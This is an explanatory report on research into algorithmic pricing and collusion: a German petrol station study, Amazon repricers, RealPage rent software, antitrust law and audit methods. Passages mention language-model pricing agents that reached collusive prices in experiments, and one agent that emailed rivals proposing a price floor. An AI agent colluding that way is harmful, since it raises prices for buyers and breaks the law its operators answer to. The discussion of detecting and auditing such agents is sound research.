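Clark and Ershov (2023) describe three obstacles to such research in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary of their study of German petrol stations with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu. Firms seldom reveal which pricing software they use, or whether they use any. They also choose when to adopt it, often for reasons that affect prices anyway. If a petrol station buys software just as a new housing estate brings in more drivers, its profits may rise even if the software is useless. And software can raise profits without weakening competition, for instance by identifying the customers or times of day for which a firm can charge more.

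A simple before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence. Researchers need to identify which firms adopted the software, separate its effect from the firms' reasons for buying it, and distinguish weaker competition from better forecasting.

### German petrol stations

Germany has unusually good data on petrol prices because, since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public transparency unit within a minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used these reports for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers calculated each station's margin by subtracting tax and the regional wholesale price from its price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) published the final version under the same title in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

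The researchers had no list of stations that had adopted pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. According to Clark and Ershov, the version that the journal accepted used four signs: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil price shocks and to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter, and about 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' promotional materials suggest that pricing software became widely available in Germany.

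Because a station's reasons for adopting the software could also affect its margin, the researchers looked at the role of petrol brands. A brand's head office can subsidise the software and train station owners to use it, and its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at any one station. Head offices had not disclosed these decisions, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. Using this share as an instrumental variable, they estimated that adoption prompted by a brand's backing raised a station's margin by about 15%.

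Local monopolies can be used to check whether the software weakened competition. If the software only forecast demand better, it should have helped a station with no rivals at least as much as any other. But margins rose only at stations with competitors. Among stations with no competitor in their postcode, the working paper found no significant change in average prices and a slight fall in the highest prices.

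The clearest comparison is among markets with only two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted. The increase was almost 40% relative to markets with no adopters. The working paper, which covered only pairs, found a 38% increase, or 3.2 cents a litre. Pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. When only one of the two stations adopted, neither margins nor prices changed.

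In Assad and colleagues' working paper, margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a pair had adopted pricing programs. At about the same time, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station in a pair also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The researchers conclude that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

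The estimates changed between versions, partly because the researchers changed the signs they used to identify adopters.

| | 2021 working paper | Version accepted by the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Rise in adopters' margins | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where every station adopted | About 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

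Every account of the study reports a rise, but its size is less certain. A 2020 version, listed under Assad at Queen's University, put the rise at 28% where both stations in a pair had adopted algorithmic pricing. After the journal had published the study, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, gave 30% for markets of two or three stations.

### Doubts about the petrol study

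Nobody has confirmed that the stations counted as adopters had bought pricing software. Every station has some week in which its behaviour changed most, so a few of these weeks will coincide by chance. Chance would not explain why so many fell in mid-2017, but a new pricing policy from head office could, even without any software. The brand-based method cannot rule this out, because a new policy would also affect many of a brand's stations at once.

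The working paper contains some evidence against that explanation. Cloud software needs a fast connection, so the researchers repeated the analysis using local broadband quality to predict adoption, and found similar but somewhat larger effects. An ordinary change of policy seems unlikely to depend on local broadband. On the other hand, a trade magazine reported that the Danish vendor a2i Systems had offered its software in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there.

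Even if the stations did adopt software, it may not have learned to collude. The researchers do not know which program any station used. If neighbouring stations bought the same one, the vendor could have been the hub in hub-and-spoke collusion. The researchers also know little about how the programs work. To Assad and colleagues, the published description of a2i's algorithm seems closer to passive learning from past data than to Q-learning, and it does not mention experimenting with prices. Passive learners that always choose whichever price is most profitable at the moment cannot reach a collusive equilibrium.

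The year's delay is the best evidence of learning, though it is far shorter than the 97 years that Calvano and Calzolari's programs would have needed on average at one price change an hour. Commercial programs may be much faster because they train on past data before they start. People could also have caused the delay, if vendors updated the software or owners adjusted its settings, although one vendor claims that 80–90% of owners don't change the default operation. The working paper's data end in December 2018, so they could include at most about six months of higher margins after the delay for a station that adopted in mid-2017.

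The stations' price responses are ambiguous too. A competitive firm matches a rival's price cut at once, but in Ezrachi and Stucke's Predictable Agent scenario, the same response discourages discounts. The researchers themselves say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

A program that responds quickly can raise prices without having learned anything. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied this using hourly prices from five large online retailers. Their online appendix lists more than three million price observations for seven brands of allergy medicine. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one daily, and two only once a week. The faster retailers appeared to use automated rules that respond to their rivals' prices.

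The two-seller market from the simulations illustrates why speed matters. If both sellers set their prices at the same moment, the Nash price is 1.47 and each seller earns 0.22 a round. Suppose instead that one seller fixes its price for the week, and the other sees that price and chooses its most profitable reply within the hour. The slow seller then does best by charging 1.64, and the fast seller replies with 1.55. The slow seller earns 0.24 a round and the fast one 0.30, both more than at the Nash price.

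The slow seller leaves its price at 1.64 because it knows the fast seller would respond to a cut. Cutting to 1.50 would raise the slow seller's profit from 0.24 to 0.25 if the fast seller stayed at 1.55. But the fast seller would drop to 1.48 within the hour, and the slow seller would earn only 0.23 for the rest of the week.

The effect is stronger if the fast seller's program copies its rival's price. Both sellers then charge whatever the slow seller chooses, so the slow seller sets the monopoly price of 1.92. The fast seller would prefer to undercut that price if it could reconsider. But Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* explains that software lets a firm commit to a rule in the short run, which can change how its rivals set prices.

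None of this is collusion by Harrington's definition if the fast seller is only making its most profitable reply and not punishing anyone. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022), a law review article, treats these price increases as a separate kind of harm to consumers. It argues that they come from ordinary features of algorithms already in wide use, including at Amazon and Walmart.com.

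Brown and MacKay's data show that retailers differ in speed and that the fast ones seem to follow rules. The conclusion that this raises prices comes from their model, which also predicts that prices will differ between sellers and that mergers will raise prices more than they otherwise would.

The same mechanism, in its simplest form, cannot explain the German result. In the example above, one fast seller is enough to raise prices, but margins at pairs of German stations did not change when only one station adopted algorithmic pricing. The mechanism should also take less than a year to work, since the slow seller only has to understand how its rival will respond.

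### Repricers on Amazon

Repricers were already common on Amazon a decade ago. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) identified more than 500 sellers of popular products whose prices closely tracked a rival's. This method has the same weakness as the German one, since a diligent person can also track a rival's price, but would struggle to do so for hundreds of products around the clock.

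In *The Buy Box and Algorithmic Pricing in Focus*, Wilson told Website Magazine that 60% of these sellers charged more than the lowest price available for the product. Amazon was still much more likely to feature them in the "buy box", the panel with the button that most shoppers click. Sellers have less reason to undercut each other if the cheapest one does not reliably win the sale.

Adopting repricing software can still start a price war. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that merchants who began using a repricer cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%. This is the clearest evidence from a real market that pricing software can benefit buyers.

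Vendors of repricers then developed *resetting* to end these price wars. Suppose that two sellers' programs undercut each other by a cent at a time until they reach a floor of $10. One is also set to jump to $20 every night. The other, still following its original rule, moves to $19.99, and the descent begins again. This works even if neither program can learn or interpret the price increase. The feedback loop resembles the one that produced the $23 million biology book, except that a limit and a schedule keep the price within a range that buyers will pay.

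Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. This would almost exactly cancel the earlier fall of about 10% if the same product went through both changes. His model predicts that the average price over a cycle will equal the monopoly price, so prices could rise much further if more sellers used resetting. However, these cycles were relatively rare, even though he had selected products with at least one merchant using a repricer.

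The American Antitrust Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter enforcement, argues that pricing algorithms lower prices only briefly before raising them. Musolff's results support this for markets where sellers adopt resetting, but not yet for most of the products he studied. The institute also argues that no pricing tool could be profitable if it lowered prices in all conditions. This doesn't follow, because a seller that cuts its price by 17% may gain enough customers to profit, even if all the sellers would have been better off without the tool.

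Recent research suggests that the effect of pricing programs on prices may depend on how people shop. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated sellers whose programs choose both a price and an advertising bid, and tested the predictions on a large Amazon dataset. When shoppers find it hard to compare products, the programs can learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers sellers' costs and brings prices below the competitive level. When shoppers compare more, prices end up above that level. Amazon shoppers typically scan just 15 products, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Coordination between programs could therefore help buyers in some markets while reducing the platform's advertising revenue. But this mechanism was found in simulations, and nobody has observed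 commercial programs learning it.

### Rent-setting software

American landlords often use software that recommends a rent for each apartment. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) had an advantage over the German study because it identified many adopters directly, from industry surveys, press releases and management companies' social media profiles. It combined this information with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings had adopted such software. Nearly all of these buildings used YieldStar or LRO. RealPage, which sells YieldStar and is the main defendant in American lawsuits over rents, bought LRO in 2017.

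Landlords reply that the software follows demand better than people do. *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, published by the apartment association AAMD, points out that a day's rent on an empty apartment is lost, unlike the sale of a pair of shoes, which can still be made tomorrow. It adds that the programs recommend lower rents when apartments sit empty.

Calder-Wang and Kim found strong evidence for this reply. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used the software charged lower rents than similar buildings nearby and had fewer empty apartments. Coordination would have had the opposite effect. In the recovery of 2014–2016, the same buildings charged more and had more empty apartments, but either better forecasting or coordination would produce that result.

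To separate coordination from better forecasting, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Better forecasting alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. The share of buildings using the other program made no detectable difference. This pattern suggests coordination through each vendor's program, although buildings using the same program might also face the same rising costs.

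Calder-Wang and Kim then tested for coordination more formally. A landlord maximising its own profit counts every tenant who leaves for another building as a loss. Landlords maximising joint profit do not count a tenant who moves to another building in the group as a loss, so they have reason to set higher rents. The researchers estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, calculated the costs each assumption implied, and checked which costs were more plausible. Before the 2017 acquisition, the joint-profit assumption fitted better for users of each program. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs, and the result for the merged company was also inconclusive.

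Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the difference in rent at $25 a month per apartment in 2019. They give a national total of about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on their 4.2 million apartments comes to $1.26 billion. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost to renters at $3.8 billion in 2023. This estimate covers only the effect of coordination, so it leaves out any benefit from more responsive rents.

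The two estimates are not independent, because the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes its measures of demand from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work. If one building raises its rent by 1%, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79%, but if every building does so, demand falls by only 1.93%. The Council assumed that this figure falls linearly from 4.79 to 1.93 as more buildings use the software, which puts it at about 4.08 at 25% usage. A textbook formula sets a seller's most profitable margin, as a share of price, at one divided by this figure, so the margin rises from 21% to 25% of the rent. If costs don't change, the rent goes up by about 5%. The calculation shows how much coordination would cost renters if landlords coordinated fully, but it doesn't test whether they do.

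Even the $25 may be less surprising than it seems. Landlords have little to gain from coordinating when their buildings are nearly full, according to a PYMNTS article that draws on research by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. A building with two empty apartments can take only two tenants from a more expensive rival, so the two landlords compete for few tenants even without coordinating.

Another possibility is that the software raises rents by pooling information. Landlords who learn more about local demand may charge different rents even if each still maximises its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, aims to separate this effect from collusion. Until that work is complete, the better fit of the joint-profit model is evidence of coordination but not proof.

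### Has anyone found learned collusion?

No study described here establishes that programs in a real market learned to collude on their own. The German study comes closest. In February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim wrote that it and their own work were the only empirical research on algorithmic collusion they knew of.

| Study | Effect on prices | Link to software | Learned collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
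| Assad and colleagues | Higher margins where all stations adopt | Probable, but adoption is inferred | Possible; the delay and the matching of cuts suggest it |
| Brown and MacKay | Higher in the model | Fast retailers appear to use rules | Not needed |
| Musolff | Lower at first, higher after resetting | Strong | No; vendors designed the strategy |
| Calder-Wang and Kim | Lower in a recession, higher in a recovery | Strong; many adopters are known | Not tested; a shared vendor is the likelier route |

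The evidence that software affects prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it learns to collude. The distinction may not matter much to a renter or a driver, since resetting and shared software can raise prices without learning. But it affects who is responsible, because a vendor chose to sell a resetting strategy and somebody decided what the rent software should maximise.

Better price data alone would probably not settle the question, because outside researchers cannot force a petrol station's software to cut its price, or erase its memory, as they can with a simulated program. As a more modest step, Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. This would confirm which stations had adopted such software and show whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program.

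## What the law counts as collusion

In Europe and the United States, liability for collusion depends on how firms arrived at their prices. Suppose Clark and Ershov's census went ahead and confirmed that two neighbouring petrol stations had bought learning programs that punish each other's price cuts. Drivers would be paying too much, and Harrington would call it collusion, but the stations would probably have broken no law, and no authority would have to act. Proof that the software retaliates may not be enough for a fine, although a single email between the two managers can be. Anyone who monitors a market needs to know this before deciding which evidence to collect.

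### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have interpreted this to require an agreement among competitors to limit competition. The Supreme Court described such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" in 1946 and as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" in 1984. Plaintiffs also need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. According to Harrington, successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence of communication.

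Managers who silently expect each other to punish price cuts have a meeting of minds in the ordinary sense, but courts allow this and call it *conscious parallelism*. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a firm may raise its price while "counting on its competitors to do likewise", as long as it doesn't communicate with them about it.

Judge Stephen Breyer argued in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable but that courts have no enforceable remedy for it, since they can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Proof is difficult too. If one petrol station raises its price and another follows, the first may have invited the second to collude, or crude oil may have become more expensive for both. Harrington argues that courts penalise communication because they cannot observe managers' thoughts to tell these cases apart.

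In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers agreements between firms and also *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. This is broader than the American wording, but each firm may still take its competitors' likely conduct into account. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, gives two reasons why tacit collusion falls outside Article 101: authorities might punish innocent firms whose prices merely move together, and tacit collusion is rare. Pricing software could make tacit collusion more common, but it would not make innocent firms easier to recognise.

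### The poster sellers' emails

Existing law is enough when people make an agreement and software carries it out. The CMA's *Case 50223* (2016) sets out a British case about posters email by email, and shows what the proof can look like. GB eye produced posters and sold them on Amazon, where it competed with Trod, one of its own wholesale customers. Trod complained that GB eye kept undercutting it. In March 2011, GB eye tried raising some prices to placate Trod, and its orders fell from 416 one Monday to 231 the next. The two firms then agreed not to undercut each other where no third seller was cheaper.

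Trod's repricing software nearly caused the plan to fail. It kept undercutting GB eye after GB eye raised its prices, so GB eye lowered about five prices to test whether Trod had switched it off. A GB eye employee asked Trod to "switch off the re-pricing against our products". The next day he told colleagues that Trod had "agreed not to undercut us on Amazon and I have agreed to reciprocate".

In April, GB eye installed its own repricer, set to match Trod and to stay 25p below other sellers. The two firms' prices were soon the same on 99% of GB eye's listings. Later that month, the program was not pricing correctly against a competitor, and to get it fixed the employee had to write to the software's supplier and explain what the program was for. The CMA cites this exchange as evidence that GB eye was using the program to match a competitor's prices rather than undercut them.

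When Trod believed that GB eye had broken its word, it threatened by email to take GB eye off its software's "ignore list" and sell GB eye's posters at a loss. This threat of punishment would interest an economist, but the case did not depend on it, because the agreement was already unlawful.

This cartel lasted more than four years, until GB eye reported it in exchange for immunity. No screen or audit had uncovered it. The CMA fined Trod £163,371, and Trod's managing director agreed not to act as a director of any British company for five years (CMA, *Online sales of posters and frames*, 2016). Immunity is a powerful tool against conventional cartels because someone at each firm knows about them and can confess, which nobody at Harrington's two booksellers could do.

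### Shared pricing software

In hub-and-spoke collusion, it is hard to show that firms that deal with the same supplier have also agreed with each other. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026), a law review note, finds that American courts have mostly looked for an exchange of private information.

In 2023, a federal court in Tennessee allowed tenants' claims against RealPage and its landlord customers to proceed. The most persuasive evidence of an agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its private data, knowing that RealPage would require the same from competing landlords and use all of it to recommend rents. A landlord who shares data on those terms is relying on its rivals to do the same.

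Claims that don't plausibly allege an exchange of confidential information have mostly failed. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, customers accused hotels of coordinating room prices through shared software. A Nevada court dismissed the case in 2024 because the customers had not plausibly alleged that the hotels exchanged such information. The court compared the software to a lawyer who gets better by working with each client's secrets but never agrees to pass them on. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2025. A New Jersey court dismissed a similar case against Caesars Entertainment in September 2024.

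Inspecting the software can also clear its supplier. Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, failed to have a federal lawsuit dismissed in 2024. In October 2025 it won a separate case in a California state court, where the plaintiffs had access to its source code but could not prove that the software shared confidential information between landlords. The court added that adopting the same software as a competitor is not itself an antitrust violation.

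Chen also describes a case in which doctors' associations accused MultiPlan, a pricing service for health insurers, of helping insurers hold down payments to doctors. The associations did not claim that MultiPlan's algorithm used private data. The court let the case continue because people at MultiPlan and the insurers had allegedly exchanged sensitive information in ordinary business communications.

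Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used the same program appeared to price as a group. Under the decisions above, that finding would probably not be enough to prove collusion in court without evidence of what the landlords had shared.

### The RealPage settlement

The US government's case against RealPage never reached a verdict. The government sued in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025, according to the Department of Justice's list of filings in *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc.* Rico (2025) reports that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

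National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms. RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when calculating rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. ProPublica reports that a court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

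The court approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department and states in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), although the summary beneath that headline calls the approval preliminary. Several landlords settled separately. A judge approved the agreement with Greystar in March, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). The court had entered judgment against LivCor by 1 July, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

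The settlements mainly restrict which information the software may use, and they define the restricted information broadly. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) counts as sensitive any past, present or future data about a property that could reasonably help determine its rents, but the software may still use advertised rents. A related US Department of Justice document treats an asking rent as public if a landlord gives it to anyone who reasonably presents themselves as a prospective renter. Tacit collusion requires only that two landlords' programs track and respond to each other's prices, which they can still do using advertised rents.

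This fits the Justice Department's earlier position. In a 2017 note quoted by Harrington, the department wrote that firms that independently adopt the same or similar algorithms are unlikely to be liable, even if this makes their prices more interdependent.

### New American laws

Some states and cities have gone further than the courts. Chen gives these rules and dates:

| Place | Rule | In force from |
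|---|---|---|
| New York | Treats the use of rent-recommendation software as an unlawful agreement | 15 December 2025 |
| California | Prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm in a conspiracy, or coercing others to follow its prices | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Prohibits rent software that uses competitors' nonpublic data | 1 January 2026 |
| Berkeley | Prohibits rent software that uses any competitor data | 1 March 2026 |
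| Minneapolis | Prohibits rent software that uses nonpublic data | 1 March 2026 |

California's law covers all industries. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff must still prove a violation later, but by then may have obtained the defendant's emails and code.

New York's law applies only to housing and is stricter. It covers software that combines prices, supply or lease dates from two or more owners and then recommends rents or other terms. It has no exemption for public data. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. The company had brought a similar case against Berkeley in April. Chen reports no ruling in either case as of May 2026. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. A federal bill to presume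 an agreement when pricing algorithms use competitors' private data failed in one Congress and was reintroduced in the next.

None of these laws clearly covers Harrington's booksellers, who each use their own program and exchange no private data. In Britain, the CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) discusses the risk using Ezrachi and Stucke's four routes, but the Competition Act, which the CMA enforces, still requires an agreement or a concerted practice.

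### Programs that react or learn

Neither Brambilla nor Chen describes an authority winning a case against firms whose separately written programs simply respond predictably to each other. Brambilla puts the case of the Lithuanian platform Eturas in this category, but it is better evidence about shared hubs. The travel agents in that case all used one platform, which announced the discount cap through its messaging system, and the EU's highest court allowed a presumption that they knew about it. Brambilla's other example is an Italian investigation of air fares to Sicily, which is not a finding that anybody broke the law.

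Brambilla states that no EU or national authority has penalised collusion that algorithms learn unaided. Chen reports that American enforcement has remained limited to agreements that people made.

Harrington gives two reasons why collusion by learning programs is lawful in the United States. The programs receive only ordinary market data, so there is no overt act of communication. The managers also chose their software independently and did not foresee the collusion, so they had no mutual understanding. A company can be liable for its employees' actions, but to extend this to software, a court would have to accept that two programs can understand each other's intentions, and Harrington doubts that any court would.

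Some lawyers reply that programmers can build in compliance with the Sherman Act. Harrington answers that a compliant program would only have to avoid the kinds of communication that the law forbids people from using, and could still coordinate through its prices.

His argument does not cover agents that write to each other. If a sales manager had sent GPT-5.6 Sol's proposal that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, and rivals had accepted, it would be strong evidence of an agreement. American companies can be liable for price-fixing by employees who disobeyed explicit instructions. It is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's email the same way, but a firm would be taking a considerable risk if its defense was that it did not know about the email.

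### A ban on certain pricing programs

Harrington proposes that the law should prohibit certain pricing programs outright, even if the firms have no agreement. Courts gave up on prohibiting collusion itself because they could not observe managers' strategies. Investigators can, at least in principle, observe a program's strategy by reading its code or by feeding it different market conditions and recording the prices it sets. A firm would be liable if its program rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones.

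In Harrington's simplest example, which has two sellers and two possible prices, the law could prohibit any program whose price depends on the rival's past prices. He does not recommend this rule for real markets, where sellers have good reasons to respond to each other. To find a better rule, he suggests running learning programs in simulated markets until some collude and others compete, then looking for properties that only the colluding ones have. Researchers would then prohibit those properties and rerun the simulations to check that high prices become less common and competitive prices don't change.

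He measures a proposed rule by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(prohibited, if collusive) / P(prohibited, if competitive)

A rule with a high ratio can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a rule flags 80% of collusive programs and 5% of competitive ones, for a ratio of 16. If 20 of 1,000 programs are collusive, the rule flags 16 of them and 49 of the 980 competitive ones, so about three-quarters of the accused firms would be innocent.

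Harrington is optimistic that a good rule exists, because the legitimate benefits of pricing software do not depend on influencing rivals. A program can estimate demand, adjust to changes in stock or offer personal discounts without threatening rivals. He also expects price experiments to make coordination harder, but Hansen, Misra and Pai later found in simulations that sellers' experiments could become synchronised and keep prices high.

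Defining the prohibited property is harder than his example suggests. A ban on instantly matching rivals' price cuts would also restrict competitive shops and could protect high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, most programs cut their prices whether a rival had lowered or raised its own, so under a test of responses to cuts alone, a general reaction could be mistaken for punishment. A ban on punishment would also miss high prices that don't depend on it, such as those from resetting or from sellers repricing at different speeds. Chen makes a broader version of this criticism and favours rules on data, design and transparency alongside antitrust law.

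Such a ban might not need a new statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. The FTC has used it mainly against firms that invited a rival to collude when there was no proof that the rival accepted. Harrington thinks Section 5 could also cover collusive programs, though the FTC might have to weigh each program's benefits against its harm instead of banning a whole class of them.

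### The case for leaving the law alone

Harrington raises the sceptics' main objection himself, that he may have offered a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. When he wrote, nobody had found programs colluding on their own in a real market. The German petrol study has since made such collusion more credible, but it did not identify the stations' software or show how it worked.

The harms of a bad rule are easier to demonstrate. Repricers have lowered some prices on Amazon, and landlords who used pricing software charged less in a recession. A broad ban would put such benefits at risk. Under a vague rule, firms that cannot tell whether their software is legal may give up useful programs. A vague rule also deters collusion poorly, because innocent and guilty firms face similar odds of punishment.

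These are good reasons to reject a broad ban on algorithms that respond to rivals. They are weaker reasons to reject a rule on private data, because a firm can follow that rule without predicting what its software will learn. But a rule on private data could also reach further than intended. Chen warns that bills outlawing any pricing algorithm that uses competitors' nonpublic data could threaten ride-hailing companies, since one court has allowed a claim that treats Uber's drivers as competitors whose prices Uber sets.

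### Certification before use

Regulators could also require approval before a program makes any market decisions. Brambilla recommends design constraints, compulsory audits and compliance certificates, and considers strict liability, which would make developers or users responsible for collusive software without proof of fault. For an AI agent, certification would mean passing a test before it could set prices or place orders.

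Certifying that a program will charge competitive prices would be hard, because learning programs change after the test and collusion also depends on the other sellers. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek sellers charged much more when competing with Gemini than when competing only with each other. Bichler and colleagues found that language models set high or competitive prices depending on how the models were connected to the market. An examiner would therefore have to test the model with its instructions, its data and a range of likely rivals, and repeat the test whenever any of these changed.

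It would be more practical to certify only that an agent receives no private data from competitors and cannot write to them about prices. The Yardi case suggests that examiners can check at least the first condition from the code, without deciding whether a price of 1.60 is too high.

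## How collusion between algorithms can be detected

Checking whether a program receives rivals' private data requires no judgment about its prices. All the other ways of detecting collusion require some idea of how competing sellers would behave. They also differ in how much access they need. A shopper sees only prices, while a software vendor may hold the code, settings and sales records of several competitors. The table starts with the check that needs the least access.

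| Check | What the investigator needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Price screen | Public prices, preferably with costs | Anyone, though a platform also sees sales |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities | The seller, its vendor, or an authority with the records |
| Sandbox test | A working copy of the program and its memory | The vendor, or an authority that can demand a copy |
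| Inspection | Prompts, code and settings | The vendor and seller together, or an authority |
| Reading stated reasoning | A language model's stored reasoning | Whoever runs the model, or an authority |

Sellers and the vendors of their pricing software have the best access to the algorithms' records but the least reason to look for collusion, since high prices benefit sellers and help vendors keep their customers. A competition authority has a reason to look, but it usually has to justify a demand for records, and at that stage its only evidence is often a price screen.

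### Screens on public prices

The most direct screen compares prices with costs. In the four-seller market, competing sellers charge 33% more than cost, and sellers at the monopoly price charge about 105% more. But the competitive margin depends on how many sellers there are and how similar their products seem. Two competing sellers with the same demand formula charge 1.47. If four sellers charged 1.47, an investigator using the two-seller market as a benchmark would consider their margins normal, even though the sellers would be collecting 27% of the extra profit available to a monopolist.

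Outsiders may know how a cost has changed even when they don't know its level, as with the wholesale price of petrol. Suppose every seller's cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10. The demand formula implies that the Nash price rises by almost the same amount, from 1.33 to 1.43, while the monopoly price rises by only about 0.025, because a larger increase would drive away too many buyers. Prices that barely move when costs do are therefore a warning sign of collusion. Colluding sellers may also avoid changing their prices in case rivals mistake the change for cheating.

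This screen relies on assumptions about demand. With some other demand curves, a monopolist raises its price by more than the increase in cost. Steady prices are also normal where costs are steady. In Lee's experiment, prices stabilized in 16 of 20 runs when Claude and DeepSeek shared a market but in only one when Gemini and GPT did, yet the two pairings had almost the same collusion index (0.33 and 0.35). A screen for low variation would also miss resetting on Amazon, in which prices fall all day and jump every night.

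Investigators can also screen for a date when margins rose without a matching change in demand. Assad and colleagues used sudden changes in behaviour to infer which petrol stations had adopted pricing software. A rival's closure or a new head-office policy can also cause such changes. The method also depends on the sellers having competed at first. Every Claude seller in Lee's experiment started at a price of 2.50 and then lowered it, so an investigator looking for a sudden increase would have found a price cut.

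Investigators can also test whether sellers follow each other's price rises, by predicting each seller's price from its own last price and its rival's. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* applies this test to pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, using the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment. When a rival's price was 0.10 higher in one round, the seller's predicted price in the next round was about 0.008 higher with the profit wording and about 0.017 higher with the sales wording. But the profit wording had produced the high prices, while average prices with the sales wording were slightly below the Nash price, so the test would have made the competitive markets look more suspicious.

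This is probably because sellers who have settled on a high price make few price changes for each other to follow, whereas competitors keep reacting to each other. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers showed the opposite pattern and followed each other more closely under the profit wording, so the screen's accuracy also depends on the model. Shared information can also make prices move together without collusion. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all face higher demand during the week and can be expected to charge more then.

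### Regret audits

A regret audit measures a seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by charging a different price, given what its rivals charged. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05, any one of them could have earned 0.154 more per round by cutting its price to about 1.60. At the Nash price of 1.33, regret is zero. An auditor who failed every seller with a regret above 0.10 would catch the sellers at 2.05 and pass those at 1.33, without needing evidence of threats or messages.

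Nobody observed how much the seller would have sold at 1.60, so the auditor has to estimate it. Hartline and colleagues designed an audit in 2024, and revised it in 2025, that makes this estimate from the seller's own experiments. In each round, the seller records the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability that its program would choose each possible price. The auditor then works through four steps.

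1. Estimate sales at each price. Suppose the program charges 1.60 at random in 1% of rounds and sells to 59% of buyers when it does. The auditor divides 0.59 by 0.01 and enters 59 for those rounds and zero for all the others, which gives the correct average of 0.59.
2. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have earned the most. The gains, weighted by how often the seller used each price, add up to its swap regret.
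3. Repeat the calculation for every cost that the authority considers plausible, and keep the lowest result.
4. Add a margin for statistical error, and pass the seller if the total is no more than twice a chosen threshold.

The audit uses swap regret because a seller with private information could otherwise hide collusion. In an example from the 2024 paper, one of two sellers can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all buyers would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But every time it charged 0.66, it could have earned more by charging 0.60, and its swap regret includes that gain.

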